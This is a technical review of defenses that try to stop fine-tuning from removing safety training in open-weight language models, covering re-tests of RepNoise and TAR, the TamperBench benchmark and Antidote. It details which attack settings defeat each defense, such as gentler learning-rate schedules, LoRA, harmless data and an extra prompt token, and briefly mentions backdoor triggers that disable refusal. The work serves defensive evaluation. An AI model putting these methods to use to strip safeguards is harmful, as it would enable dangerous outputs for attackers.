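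| Chance of success per run | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

This attack succeeds in 30% of runs, so an evaluator who reports one run will call the defense a success 70% of the time. An attacker who runs it ten times will almost always get through. If an attacker would otherwise need one run, the defense still raises the average number needed to 1/0.3, or about 3.3. This is a modest increase in the attacker's work, since each run takes the same work as the original attack.

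The same formula indicates how little a failed attack proves. If n runs all fail, the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If an attack fails in its only run, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 95%. The limit falls to 63% after three failures with no successes, 45% after five, and below 10% only after 29. Each score in RepNoise's main table comes from a single run, so an attack that failed there could still succeed in most runs.

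Five runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If one of the five succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is from under 1% to 72%. The re-tests therefore show that the attacks can succeed, which is enough to refute a worst-case claim, but they give only a rough idea of how many attempts an attacker would need.

### Standard training code, and errors in the original test

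Qi and colleagues next repeated the attacks with their own code, built on Hugging Face's standard fine-tuning program, and kept the same nominal settings. These attacks succeeded more consistently against RepNoise than those run with the original code, and made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. They were also generally more consistent and more successful against TAR.

The researchers describe the training program as the only difference in the RepNoise comparison, but their appendix lists others. Their version computed the loss on the answers alone, and it sampled the model's replies at random, whereas the original always chose the most probable token. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate one cause, but it does show that a competent researcher who reimplemented the attack from its description, using the most common tools, would have reached a different conclusion about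 the defense.

One of those differences corrected an error. To process several texts together, a training program adds filler tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. The loss should ignore this padding, but the RepNoise code included it, along with the question. Each update therefore partly trained the model to predict filler. This probably weakened the attack, although Qi and colleagues did not measure the effect of correcting this error alone. The error can't fully explain the reported gain, because fine-tuning with the same faulty code still raised the undefended model's harmfulness score to as much as 0.74.

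They also found two problems with the data. First, the test questions should have been new to the attacked models, but 75.3% of the test items also appeared in the data that Rosati and colleagues used for both the defense and the attack. Second, BeaverTails contains repeated questions whose answers have conflicting safety labels. The RepNoise code used individual labels instead of a majority vote, which may have let unsuitable examples into all three sets.

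The overlap could have biased the result in either direction, because training on the test questions should make both the attack and the defense look stronger. Qi and colleagues kept the flawed data for their main re-tests so that the scores would be comparable. They then built a clean version with 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions, with no overlap between the two sets or with the defense's training data. On the clean data, they found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models. But they ran this test with their own training code, and the gain had already disappeared on the original data when they used that code, so this result can't be used to determine how much the overlap contributed to the published scores.

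### Early instability that looked like resistance

One of the three repeated TAR attacks gave results that varied widely from seed to seed. Qi and colleagues changed only its learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the weight updates changes during training. In the modified attack, the learning rate rose more slowly at the start and then declined gradually instead of staying constant. With the developers' own code, this attack consistently restored most of the model's accuracy on the biology questions, and it worked even better with the standard training program. It needed no more computation than the original attack.

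Qi and colleagues designed this change after examining how TAR worked. Under the original schedules, the gradients were very large during the first few steps and the attacker's loss jumped. They suspect that the resulting oversized updates damaged the model so badly that the rest of the attack could not repair it. When training began with smaller updates, the jump largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly toward zero. They conclude that TAR's effect may depend on instability in the first steps, which ordinary methods for stabilizing training can prevent.

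Tamirisa and colleagues interpret similar loss curves as evidence that the defense works as intended. In one of their 1,000-step attacks, the attacker's loss never fell below 7 and stopped improving after about 200 steps. The same attack recovered the suppressed knowledge from a model protected by another method, LLMU, in under 20 steps. For about the first 200 steps of the attack on TAR, the model spread its predictions almost evenly over all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, the high-entropy outcome that TAR's training rewards.

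The two accounts are compatible. TAR's simulated attacks on biology knowledge all began at the full learning rate, so the model was not trained to resist attacks that start at a lower rate. Qi and colleagues themselves remark that the early instability makes sense for a method that tries to maximize entropy after an attack. The disagreement is about how much credit the defense should get for that instability. A customer who fine-tunes the model once with a poor schedule would end up with a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, along with much else, but an attacker would try a different schedule. The image defenses that Athalye and colleagues defeated in 2018 by getting around spoiled gradients had a similar weakness.

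### What the average hid

Switching the attack from full fine-tuning to LoRA broke TAR, with all other hyperparameters unchanged. Tamirisa and colleagues found this in their own tests, and Qi and colleagues reproduced it. Every simulated attack in TAR's training on biology changed all the weights, so the failure is not surprising. It hardly affected the headline figure because that was a mean over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA.

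Some arithmetic shows how little two attacks can move such a mean. The first version of the TAR paper gave an average accuracy of 31.3% after the attacks. Suppose that the two LoRA attacks had restored accuracy to 65%, a value chosen here for illustration. The other 26 would then have averaged

$$\frac{28 \times 31.3 - 2 \times 65}{26} \approx 28.7\%$$

If LoRA had failed as completely as the other attacks, the headline figure would have been 28.7% instead of 31.3%. A popular and inexpensive method completely defeated the defense, yet this changed the headline by only 2.6 points. Giving full fine-tuning and LoRA equal weight would have produced an average of about 47%, and the worst case was 65%.

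These summaries of the same results are all correct, but the paper's average describes only an attacker who picks one of the 28 settings at random. Qi and colleagues recommend that averages account for groups of near-identical attacks and that security evaluations emphasize the attacks that succeeded.

Averaging over seeds can hide a defense's failures in the same way. If three runs of an attack end at 28%, 28% and 65%, the attack failed twice and succeeded once, and the attacker would keep the third model. The mean of about 40% makes the defense look partially resistant.

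### Recovery from harmless data

The developers of both defenses describe them as removing harmful information from the model. Qi and colleagues propose a simple test of such a claim. If the information is gone, fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain it should not bring it back.

They trained the RepNoise model on two sets of 100 examples, neither of which contained a harmful question. One set presented the model as an assistant that always obeys its user. The other consisted of ordinary question-and-answer pairs from Alpaca that earlier researchers had identified as damaging to safety. After five runs with each set, they tested the models on three collections of harmful requests: BeaverTails, HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench. Both sets largely restored the model's ability to answer harmful questions. The attacks required about as much computation as those in the original evaluation.

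The result with the obedient assistant is somewhat weaker evidence, because the test prompts also told the model to obey, which may have contributed to the effect. The Alpaca examples contain no such instruction. Neither result directly contradicts Rosati and colleagues' main claim, which covers only harmful data similar to the data used to train the defense. Both results are stronger evidence against the explanation that RepNoise works by removing information. They also matter in practice, since customers often fine-tune on harmless data.

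For TAR, Qi and colleagues trained only on the "retain set", the biology text whose content the defense is meant to leave alone. This also largely restored accuracy on the hazardous-biology questions, whether they used the developers' code or their own. They call this text irrelevant to weapons knowledge, but some of it may not be. Tamirisa and colleagues had used another language model to label each passage in a pool of biology-related text as cell biology or not. That gave them 7,558 passages to suppress and 42,426 to retain, and a few mislabeled passages could have taught the attacked model something relevant.

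With some settings and seeds, fine-tuning on biology text also restored the model's accuracy on WMDP's questions about chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Mislabeling is a less convincing explanation for this result, because biology text is unlikely to teach a model how to exploit software. It seems more likely that TAR had disrupted the model's general ability to answer such questions and that further training repaired it.

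Tamirisa and colleagues report a more favorable result. When they fine-tuned the corrected TAR model on economics text, its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions but only from 28.1% to 30.1% on hazardous biology questions. They used one-tenth of the re-test's learning rate and a subject further from biology. The safeguard can therefore survive harmless fine-tuning, but one example doesn't show that it usually will.

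### One extra token in the prompt

The first public TAR model's score on the biology questions rose from about 25% to above 45% after both the prompt format and the method of reading answers changed. In a smaller experiment, Qi and colleagues changed only the prompt, varying whether it used the chat format and whether it began with a special marker for the start of a text. They always took the most probable of the letters A to D as the answer.

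| Prompt | Original Llama 3 | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard layout | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Standard layout, start marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| Chat format | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Chat format, start marker | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

Adding a single token raised the first TAR model's accuracy by almost 16 points but made little difference to the original Llama. This required no fine-tuning, so anyone who formatted the prompt differently could access much of the supposedly removed knowledge. The method of reading answers also affects the scores. In the chat format, the original Llama's score drops by 14.6 points without the start marker and by 23 points with it, because the probabilities of the four letters are a poor measure of the model's knowledge when it replies in sentences. An evaluator who relied on those probabilities would underestimate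 a defended model's knowledge for the same reason.

### The corrected TAR model and what it cost

An error in the training data caused this weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues had used a set of instructions and answers to preserve the model's general abilities, but it turned out to contain a significant amount of the biology they wanted to suppress. One part of the loss therefore preserved knowledge that another part was meant to remove. They cleaned the data, retrained the model with the same method and hyperparameters, and released the result in October 2024.

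The correction solved the problem with prompts, as the last column of the table shows, but it did not make TAR resistant to the other changes. At the developers' request, Qi and colleagues ran their main tests on the corrected model, which still failed under new seeds, different training code, a gentler schedule and harmless data.

They also ran a much wider range of tests on both TAR models than the original paper had. In the following table, perplexity measures how improbable a text is under GPT-2, a small language model, so a high value suggests garbled writing. The perplexity figure comes from harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?"

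| Test | Original Llama 3 | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K, grade-school math | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH, difficult reasoning | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Perplexity on harmless biology | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

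Most of the damage to general ability was already present in the first TAR model, and the correction improved reasoning and programming. The correction mainly harmed answers about ordinary biology, which became much less fluent. When asked to define enzymes, the corrected model produced a string of unrelated word fragments in several languages.

The original evaluation measured general ability with MMLU, where TAR lost about 10 points, so it missed the near-total loss of grade-school math. MMLU only requires the model to choose a letter, while the math test requires several sentences of coherent text. The figures in the table are also best cases, because Qi and colleagues reported the better of two prompt formats for each test. When they added the start marker, the corrected model scored 0.1% on math and 0.0% on programming, while the original Llama's scores barely changed.

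TAR also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests outside biology. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR may have overwritten some of the model's earlier refusal training. An evaluation that measured only the knowledge TAR was designed to suppress would not show this side effect.

### How the developers responded

Both teams of developers were in contact with their critics. Rosati and colleagues thank Qi and Wei in the RepNoise paper for useful discussions, and Qi and colleagues thank Rosati and several TAR developers for feedback. The RepNoise paper had already disclosed some of the weaknesses, including the method's sensitivity to seeds and its failure at a higher learning rate.

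Tamirisa and colleagues published a correction in an appendix to a revised version of the TAR paper. They acknowledge both the contaminated data and the overridden seeds, and they confirm that the outcome of a 1,000-step attack varies with the order of the data. In five repeats of one such attack, the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps, then varied widely between runs. They maintain that the defense is consistent up to 500 steps against nearly all the attacks they tried.

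The revised evaluation of TAR reflects this narrower claim. The first version reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the new one uses 26 attacks of 500 steps by default and averages each over three seeds. TAR's average accuracy on hazardous biology after the attacks rose from 31.3% to 35.2%, meaning the defense did worse. But the competing methods also did worse in the new tests, and TAR still led the best of them by about 26 points. The comparison between methods therefore changed much less than the claim about how long the defense lasts.

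The correction doesn't address every criticism. None of the 26 attacks uses the slower start that worked reliably in the re-test, and still only two use LoRA. But the accuracies that Qi and colleagues report come from attacks of 1,000 steps, so they don't show whether the slower start would also defeat TAR within 500 steps.

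## Searching the attacker's settings systematically

Qi and colleagues hand-picked the changes that broke RepNoise and TAR. Hand-picking takes expertise and covers only a few defenses, and a developer can object that the re-testers just searched harder for a failure. TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues released in February 2026 and presented at the data-mining conference KDD, uses a search program to choose the attack settings and gives every model the same number of runs. It covers nine attacks and 21 open-weight models, some of which have defenses.

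### How the search works

Two of the attacks train on harmful questions and answers, one using LoRA and the other updating all the weights, and a third does the same in French. Three more, known as jailbreak-tuning, add wording from prompt-based jailbreaks to the harmful training examples. Two train only on harmless text. The last alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

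After each attack, the program measures general ability with MMLU-Pro and harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a judge that rates whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was.

For each pair of model and attack, the search program Optuna runs 40 trials. In each trial it picks a setting, runs the attack and records the score. Purely random choices would waste many trials on hopeless settings, so Optuna learns from the earlier ones. Its default method sorts the finished trials into the best few and the rest, estimates how the settings are distributed in each group, and next tries a setting s for which the ratio

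$$\frac{p(s \mid \text{best})}{p(s \mid \text{rest})}$$

is high. If the most harmful models so far came from high learning rates, for example, later trials will concentrate there. After the 40 trials, the evaluators apply the 10% capability limit and report the most harmful of the remaining runs.

The attack on the prompt representation gets no search, because one run costs seven to eight times as much as a fine-tuning run. The other eight attacks need 320 runs per model, or 6,720 for all 21 models. The search covers these settings:

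| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Any value from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ |
| Training steps | Six values from 16 to 1,024 |
| Schedule | Constant, or cosine decay |
| Prompt template | Three layouts |
| LoRA rank | 8, 16, 32 or 64 |
| Batch size, optimizer, training data | Fixed for each attack |

This search is far wider than those in most papers on defenses. Its highest learning rate is more than twelve times the highest in RepNoise's main table. But a LoRA attack has 144 combinations of steps, schedule, template and rank for each learning rate, so 40 trials sample the space sparsely.

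The list also omits some choices that matter, such as warm-up, the gradual start to training that made the attack on TAR reliable when Qi and colleagues tried it. Hossain and colleagues checked two of the fixed choices on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 70 trials for each variant of a LoRA attack. Allowing two other optimizers did not produce a stronger attack. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

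### Results for models and defenses

In its worst case, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack. In an early version of the benchmark, harmless training did much less damage, with average scores of 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and 0.41 to 0.62 for the Llama 3 models of the same size.

A high harmfulness score after an attack doesn't always mean that the attack removed much of the model's safety. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.65 in the early version before any tampering. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative about defenses, and the defenses did poorly. Hossain and colleagues re-implemented seven defenses, applied them to two models, and averaged harmfulness over the malicious attacks, using the worst setting found for each attack. Four of the seven stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average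 on both models. TAR lowered the average on one model from 0.85 to 0.79. For comparison, the undefended base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B differed by 0.07 in the early version.

The TAR model that its developers released did much better. A second judge, which broadly agreed with the main one, gave it an average of 0.41, against 0.76 for the undefended Llama 3. But before any attack, this model answered only 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, while the other released defense models answered at least 40% correctly. Some of the loss was due to formatting, since 22% of its replies contained no answer letter. When a language model rather than a script graded the replies, accuracy rose to 24%, still far below the others.

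The conclusion about defenses changed as the benchmark developed. An abstract for a workshop at ICLR 2026 described Triplet, which trains the model to group its internal representations of harmful requests together, as often the most robust defense and the best at preserving ability. In the early results, Triplet lowered average harmfulness by 0.25 but the worst case by only 0.01. After Hossain and colleagues gave the attacks longer schedules and more harmful data, Triplet lowered the average by only 0.06 under the second judge. The two averages are only loosely comparable because the judge changed, but the early results had already shown little improvement in the worst case.

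### Moving the capability limit

In the early version, relaxing the limit on capability loss from 10% to 20% raised harmfulness by 0.10 or more for three Qwen3 models and for the Llama 3 model with Triplet. Part of Triplet's apparent advantage therefore depended on the assumption that an attacker would reject a somewhat less capable model.

With no limit, the search chose a version of one Llama 3 model, defended with ReFAT, whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 40% to 0% under full fine-tuning. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would have scored about 10%. The model had therefore presumably stopped producing readable answers.

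Optuna maximizes harmfulness alone, and the evaluators apply the limit on lost ability only afterwards. If a model loses ability easily, the search may use most of its 40 trials on settings that the evaluators later discard. The reported maximum then comes from the few remaining trials and is likely to be too low, which makes such models, including some defended ones, look safer than they are. A search that accounted for lost ability from the start would probably find models within the limit that are more harmful.

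A relative limit is also unreliable when the defense itself has damaged the model. The re-implemented versions of CTRL, which rewrites training data, and T-Vaccine, a later relative of Vaccine, cut Llama 3's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 40% to about 8% before any attack. A 10% limit then lets the attack lower accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, or four or five questions on a 560-question test, so chance decides which trials pass. For CTRL, at least, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data had a similar effect, so the damage does not come from the method itself.

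Another benchmark, *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), combines safety and ability in one number instead of setting a limit. It checks the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack, multiplies the model's error rate on WMDP's biology questions by its average accuracy on three general tests, and combines the products over the whole run. TAR scored lowest of eleven models at 0.145, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 and 0.321 for a Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training (LAT).

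TAR ranks last entirely because of lost ability. Its general accuracy averaged 0.144, while its error rate on the biology questions averaged 0.917, which counts as very safe by this measure. But random guessing would give an error rate of 0.75, so the much higher rate suggests that the model often gave no usable letter. The formula counts such output as both safety and lost ability.

The small differences in this ranking mean little. With 100 questions per test, the standard error of an accuracy score is about five percentage points, far too large to separate 0.321 from 0.316. The two models also started from different versions of Llama, 3 and 3.1. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that their scores are stable when the attack's hyperparameters change, but their main comparison uses a single learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. It is therefore much less likely than TamperBench to find a setting that breaks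 a particular defense.

### Whether the defenses had a fair chance

TamperBench allows each attack 40 attempts to find effective settings but tests most defenses with one setting per model. If that setting suits the model badly, poor tuning will look like a weakness in the defense. Hossain and colleagues checked their re-implementations before the main tests, usually under conditions close to those in the original papers.

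| Defense | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | LoRA attack on Llama 2 | Harmfulness 0.03, against 0.18 undefended |
| CTRL | LoRA attack on Llama 3.1 | 0.37, against 0.58 undefended |
| TAR | Five attacks from the TAR paper | 0.717, against 0.760 undefended |
| T-Vaccine | Training data with 10% harmful examples | 7% harmful answers; the original paper reported 15% |
| CRL (the method behind Triplet) | A prompt attack | 5% success, against 15% undefended |
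| SDD | 10 harmful examples | Resisted, roughly as published |
| RSN-Tune | Harmless fine-tuning | No clear benefit, also with the original code |

Most of the defenses work in some settings, so faulty code probably doesn't explain all the failures. But some of the checks are very mild. The attack in the Booster check brought the undefended model only to 0.18, and CRL was designed to resist altered prompts, not fine-tuning.

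The defenses' published settings didn't always work. SDD, which trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, had little effect until the evaluators raised its learning rate to forty times the published value. CTRL's published 50 passes over the data ruined the model, so the evaluators used five. If a defense needs this much adjustment to work at all, its default settings may well be far from its best ones on a new model.

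Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned two defenses as well, Booster and a simplified TAR whose simulated attack takes one step instead of 64. Booster tries to reduce how much an attacker gains from a step of harmful training. If ℓ_safe is the loss on safe answers and h the loss on harmful ones, it minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[\,h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla h(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

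The bracketed term is the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step of size α, and λ is its weight. The search covered 30 versions of each defense, which differed in λ, α, the learning rate, the amount of data and several other settings.

Running the full attack search against every version would have taken 30 × 40 = 1,200 runs for one attack on one model. Hossain and colleagues instead weakened the attack, found its most harmful setting on the undefended model, and used that setting against all 30 versions. They looked for the version with the lowest harmfulness after the attack.

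### One defense, two honest conclusions

Against the weak attack, Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the strong one, it did almost nothing.

A paper that tested only the weak attack could truthfully report that Booster removes 88% of the harmfulness, and another that used the strong attack on the same model could just as truthfully report that Booster is useless. A reader who saw only one of the papers couldn't tell from the score how close its attack was to the strongest one available.

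Booster's formula suggests why the defense may work less well against stronger attacks. The method makes one simulated step less useful to the attacker, which may help if a mild attack stays close enough to the released weights. A stronger attack moves further away, into a region the simulated step gives little information about. This explanation is plausible, but the test does not establish it.

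Which conclusion matters depends on the threat model. A fine-tuning provider may be able to restrict its customers to settings close to those of the weak attack, and a drop from 0.56 to 0.07 would then be valuable. A claim about open-weight models must be based on the strong attack.

The gain of 0.49 is probably an overestimate even for weak attacks. The attack setting was the worst one for the undefended model, and nobody searched again for the setting that would do the most damage to the defended one. The figure is therefore the gain at one setting, which can be much larger than the worst-case gain over all weak attacks. The search also tuned Booster against the same attack used to test it, and choosing the best of 30 versions favors those that scored well by chance. The low score alone doesn't show that the model stayed useful, because the tuning objective included no measure of general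 ability.

Booster failed against the strong attack with settings that the search had chosen for their performance against the weak one. The test shows that good results against weak attacks do not carry over to strong ones, but Booster might do better with different settings.

### Errors from keeping the highest of forty scores

Scores vary from run to run even when the settings don't, and a search that keeps the highest score tends to keep a lucky one. Suppose that 40 settings are all equally harmful, with a true score of μ, and that the measured scores scatter around μ with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be

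$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \approx \mu + 2.16\,\sigma$$

With μ = 0.75 and σ = 0.03, values chosen only for illustration, the evaluator would report about 0.81. The error is usually smaller in a real search, because the settings differ in how harmful they are. But Optuna concentrates its later trials on similar, promising settings, which makes the example more realistic.

A model that scores worst because of a lucky training seed really is harmful, but luck with the test questions or the judge is measurement error, so the winning model needs to be tested again on new questions. Retraining at the winning setting with several new seeds shows what another attacker who copied the setting would typically get. TamperBench reports the score from the same trial that won the selection, so its worst-case figures mix the effects of the setting, the seed and measurement error.

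The rule for picking the best result can greatly change the measured success rate. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR with 96 variants of an attack that needs no fine-tuning. The attack succeeded on 26% of BeaverTails questions when a success by any variant counted, but a single variant, chosen using separate questions, succeeded on only 6%. TamperBench's rule is stricter than counting a success by any variant, because it requires one model to do well on average across questions.

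The error is too small to overturn the benchmark's main result, since subtracting 0.06 from 0.74 leaves 0.68, which is still the score of a very harmful model. The error also partly cancels when the evaluator compares defended and undefended models, because both get 40 trials. Less of it cancels if the defended model's scores vary more between runs, as they did in the re-tests of RepNoise and TAR. Small differences, such as TAR's 0.06, are therefore hard to interpret without repeated runs.

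The capability test adds an error of its own. At an accuracy of 40%, the standard error on 560 questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{560}} \approx 0.02$$

The limit allows accuracy to drop from 40% to 36%, which is only two standard errors. A model whose true accuracy has fallen to 34%, a relative loss of 15%, would still pass about one time in six. If the most damaged models also tend to be the most harmful, the search will favor those that passed by luck. The early version used 140 questions, which gives a standard error of 4 percentage points, as large as the permitted drop. The evaluator can easily fix this by re-testing only the winning model on more questions, since MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000.

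Forty trials can also miss the worst setting. If a share q of the search space breaks a defense, 40 random trials all miss it with probability (1 − q)⁴⁰, which is 13% when q is 5% and 67% when q is 1%. Optuna does better than random search when results at nearby settings help locate the region, but it has no advantage when the region is narrow and nearby results show no sign of it. Re-testing can correct a reported maximum that is too high because of noise, but the maximum may still be too low because the search was incomplete.

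### Learning rates and epochs in the Antidote paper

An earlier, smaller sweep gave similar results. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) varied the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes over the training data) and concluded that large values of either undo existing defenses. They had a reason to look for weaknesses because they were proposing a rival method, but two of the four defenses they criticized, Vaccine and Lisa, were earlier work by Huang and other colleagues.

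They gave Llama-2-7B its safety training, then fine-tuned it on grade-school math problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in. A classifier flagged harmful answers to 1,000 requests. Subtracting each defended model's percentage from the undefended model's gives the defense gain at every learning rate, in percentage points:

| | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, harmful answers | 52.8% | 70.3% | 80.1% | 77.8% | 79.8% |
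| Gain from RepNoise | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −2.4 | 4.3 |
| Gain from Vaccine | 6.3 | 4.3 | 0.7 | −2.8 | 2.3 |
| Gain from Lisa | 0.5 | 15.3 | 15.7 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Gain from LDIFS | −0.4 | 14.2 | 21.1 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| Gain from Antidote | −0.7 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 11.0 |

The conclusion fits Lisa and LDIFS, which keep the model close to its original state during fine-tuning. Their gains were substantial at moderate learning rates but almost vanished at the highest. RepNoise and Vaccine, the two pre-release defenses, gained little at any learning rate, so something else in this setup must explain their failure. Perhaps it was the starting model, which gave harmful answers to about half the requests even when training barely changed it.

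Moderate learning rates also make LDIFS look better than it is. At 10⁻⁵, its model solved 5.4% of the math problems, compared with 23.1% for the undefended model, so LDIFS mostly prevented the model from learning anything. Lisa shows a similar pattern as the number of epochs changes. Its gain was 21 points after one epoch, when the model had hardly learned the task, and under 4 points after forty. A customer who wants a useful model will tend to choose the settings at which these defenses are weak, even without intending any harm.

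Antidote works after fine-tuning, so only a provider who controls the finished model can apply it. It runs a collection of harmful texts through the model and scores each weight by its size times the strength of the activations that reach it:

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{X \in \mathcal{D}} |w_j| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here 𝒟 is the collection of harmful texts and X_j the activation that weight w_j multiplies. Antidote then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. The ICML 2025 abstract of *Antidote* describes the method as "agnostic" to the hyperparameters of fine-tuning. The procedure never uses them, but its results partly depend on them. With Antidote, the share of harmful answers rose from 53.5% to 68.8% as the learning rate increased. It still kept a gain of 11 points at the highest learning rate and 15 points after forty epochs, clearly better than its rivals.

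Antidote is also sensitive to a setting of its own, the share of weights it removes. In one test, raising this share from 1% to 25% lowered harmful answers from 73.6% to 57.0% but cut accuracy on the customer's task from about 95% to 80%. Huang and colleagues used a different share for the math problems than for the other tasks, so a provider would have to find a suitable value for each new task.

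No outside group seems to have repeated the sweep over learning rates and epochs. The closest test is in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), which applied Antidote to models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that switches off refusal. Antidote cut the trigger's success rate from 84% to 44% on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and safety training. On base models without safety training, Antidote's removal of weights destroyed normal function. These results show that Antidote's effect depends on the starting model, but they don't test the claim about hyperparameters.

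Much of the other evidence on these settings also comes from developers of competing defenses. *Panacea* (2025) reports that Vaccine and RepNoise lose effectiveness as fine-tuning continues, and proposes a repair after fine-tuning. *Antibody* (2026) reports that Booster's harmful score rises sharply between 10 and 100 epochs and at higher learning rates. It reports that its own method's score stays below 10% at every number of epochs and rises markedly only at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which presents another defense, reports that attacks with varied learning rates succeeded 66% to 70% of the time against Vaccine and 76% to 93% against Booster.

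These papers are weak evidence about which defense is best, since researchers know their own method well and have little reason to tune a competitor's. They are better evidence that the older defenses fail at ordinary settings, because one working attack is enough to show that. Evaluators with no defense to promote got similar results. At the highest learning rate that Zloczower and colleagues used on Llama-3.1, six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. One defense, VAA, was an exception, keeping the harmfulness of the model Zephyr at or below 0.069 at every learning rate they tried. However, even before the attack, Zephyr scored only 0.425 on their capability measure with VAA, compared with 0.664 without it.

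## Continuing the same attack for longer

An attacker has to search for a better learning rate or dataset, but can lengthen an attack just by letting the program keep running. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run more, and that a few thousand extra steps add very little cost.

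Because the defender has to commit first, the attacker can decide when to stop with the model in hand, saving copies along the way and keeping the best one. Let M\*(t) be the defended model after t steps, with f for harmfulness, g for general ability and κ for the capability limit. An attacker with a budget of T steps can then reach

$$H(T) = \max\{\, f(M^*(t)) : t \le T,\; g(M^*(t)) \ge (1-\kappa)\, g(M^*) \,\}$$

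A test that stops at 500 steps therefore gives only a lower bound on what the same attack could reach in 5,000.

TamperBench's search varied the number of steps, up to 1,024, together with the other settings. Zloczower and colleagues trained for longer and held everything else fixed. They expected longer training to weaken the defenses because of what they had found in the defenses' loss functions.

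### What each defense assumes about the attacker

They surveyed fifteen defenses, twelve of them published since 2025. Twelve of the fifteen aim to keep harmful training from working, which the survey calls anchoring. The other three aim at self-destruction, where harmful training succeeds but ruins the model. All fifteen start from the same basic loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_0(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_s(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$$

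where θ is the model's weights, ℒ_s is the loss on refusals of harmful requests and ℒ_c is the loss on ordinary tasks. They differ in what they add to it, and the survey sorts the additions into four templates.

Six of the defenses train the model to stay safe under small disturbances:

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta) + \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_0(\theta+\delta)$$

Here δ is a disturbance, Δ is the set of disturbances the developer allows for, and λ is a weighting coefficient. Vaccine, the oldest of the six, trains the model against the most damaging disturbance of its internal activations up to a fixed size. The training covers only disturbances in Δ, but an attacker can change the model's weights as much as they like.

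RepNoise represents the second template, which removes harmful information from the activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_0(\theta) + \alpha\,P(\theta) - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$$

ℒ_h is the loss on harmful answers, which training increases because of the minus sign, and P penalizes any useful structure in the activations for harmful texts. In RepNoise, P is the distance between these activations and random noise. The penalty acts on the activations the model has during the developer's training, and later training can create new ones.

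The third template simulates an attack and penalizes its result:

$$\mathcal{L}_0(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta'),\qquad \theta' = \text{attack}(\theta)$$

R can penalize anything the developer does not want at the attacked weights θ′. Booster and TAR use it to penalize the attacker's progress, with TAR simulating 64 attack steps. In CTRAP, it is meant to make the model self-destruct under attack. CTRAP simulates one harmful step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token, so that harmful training should push the model toward uselessness. All three methods simulate a fixed, fairly small number of steps.

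The last template simulates nothing and ties harmful progress directly to damage elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L}_0(\theta) + K(\theta)$$

The developer computes K, the coupling term, from harmful examples and a second set that is usually harmless. SEAM, for example, trains the gradients of the harmful and the harmless loss to point in opposite directions. A harmful training step of size η then changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about

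$$-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$$

This is positive when the gradients oppose each other, so each step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. But the approximation holds only for a small step from the released weights. After many steps the weights have changed, and the two gradients may no longer conflict.

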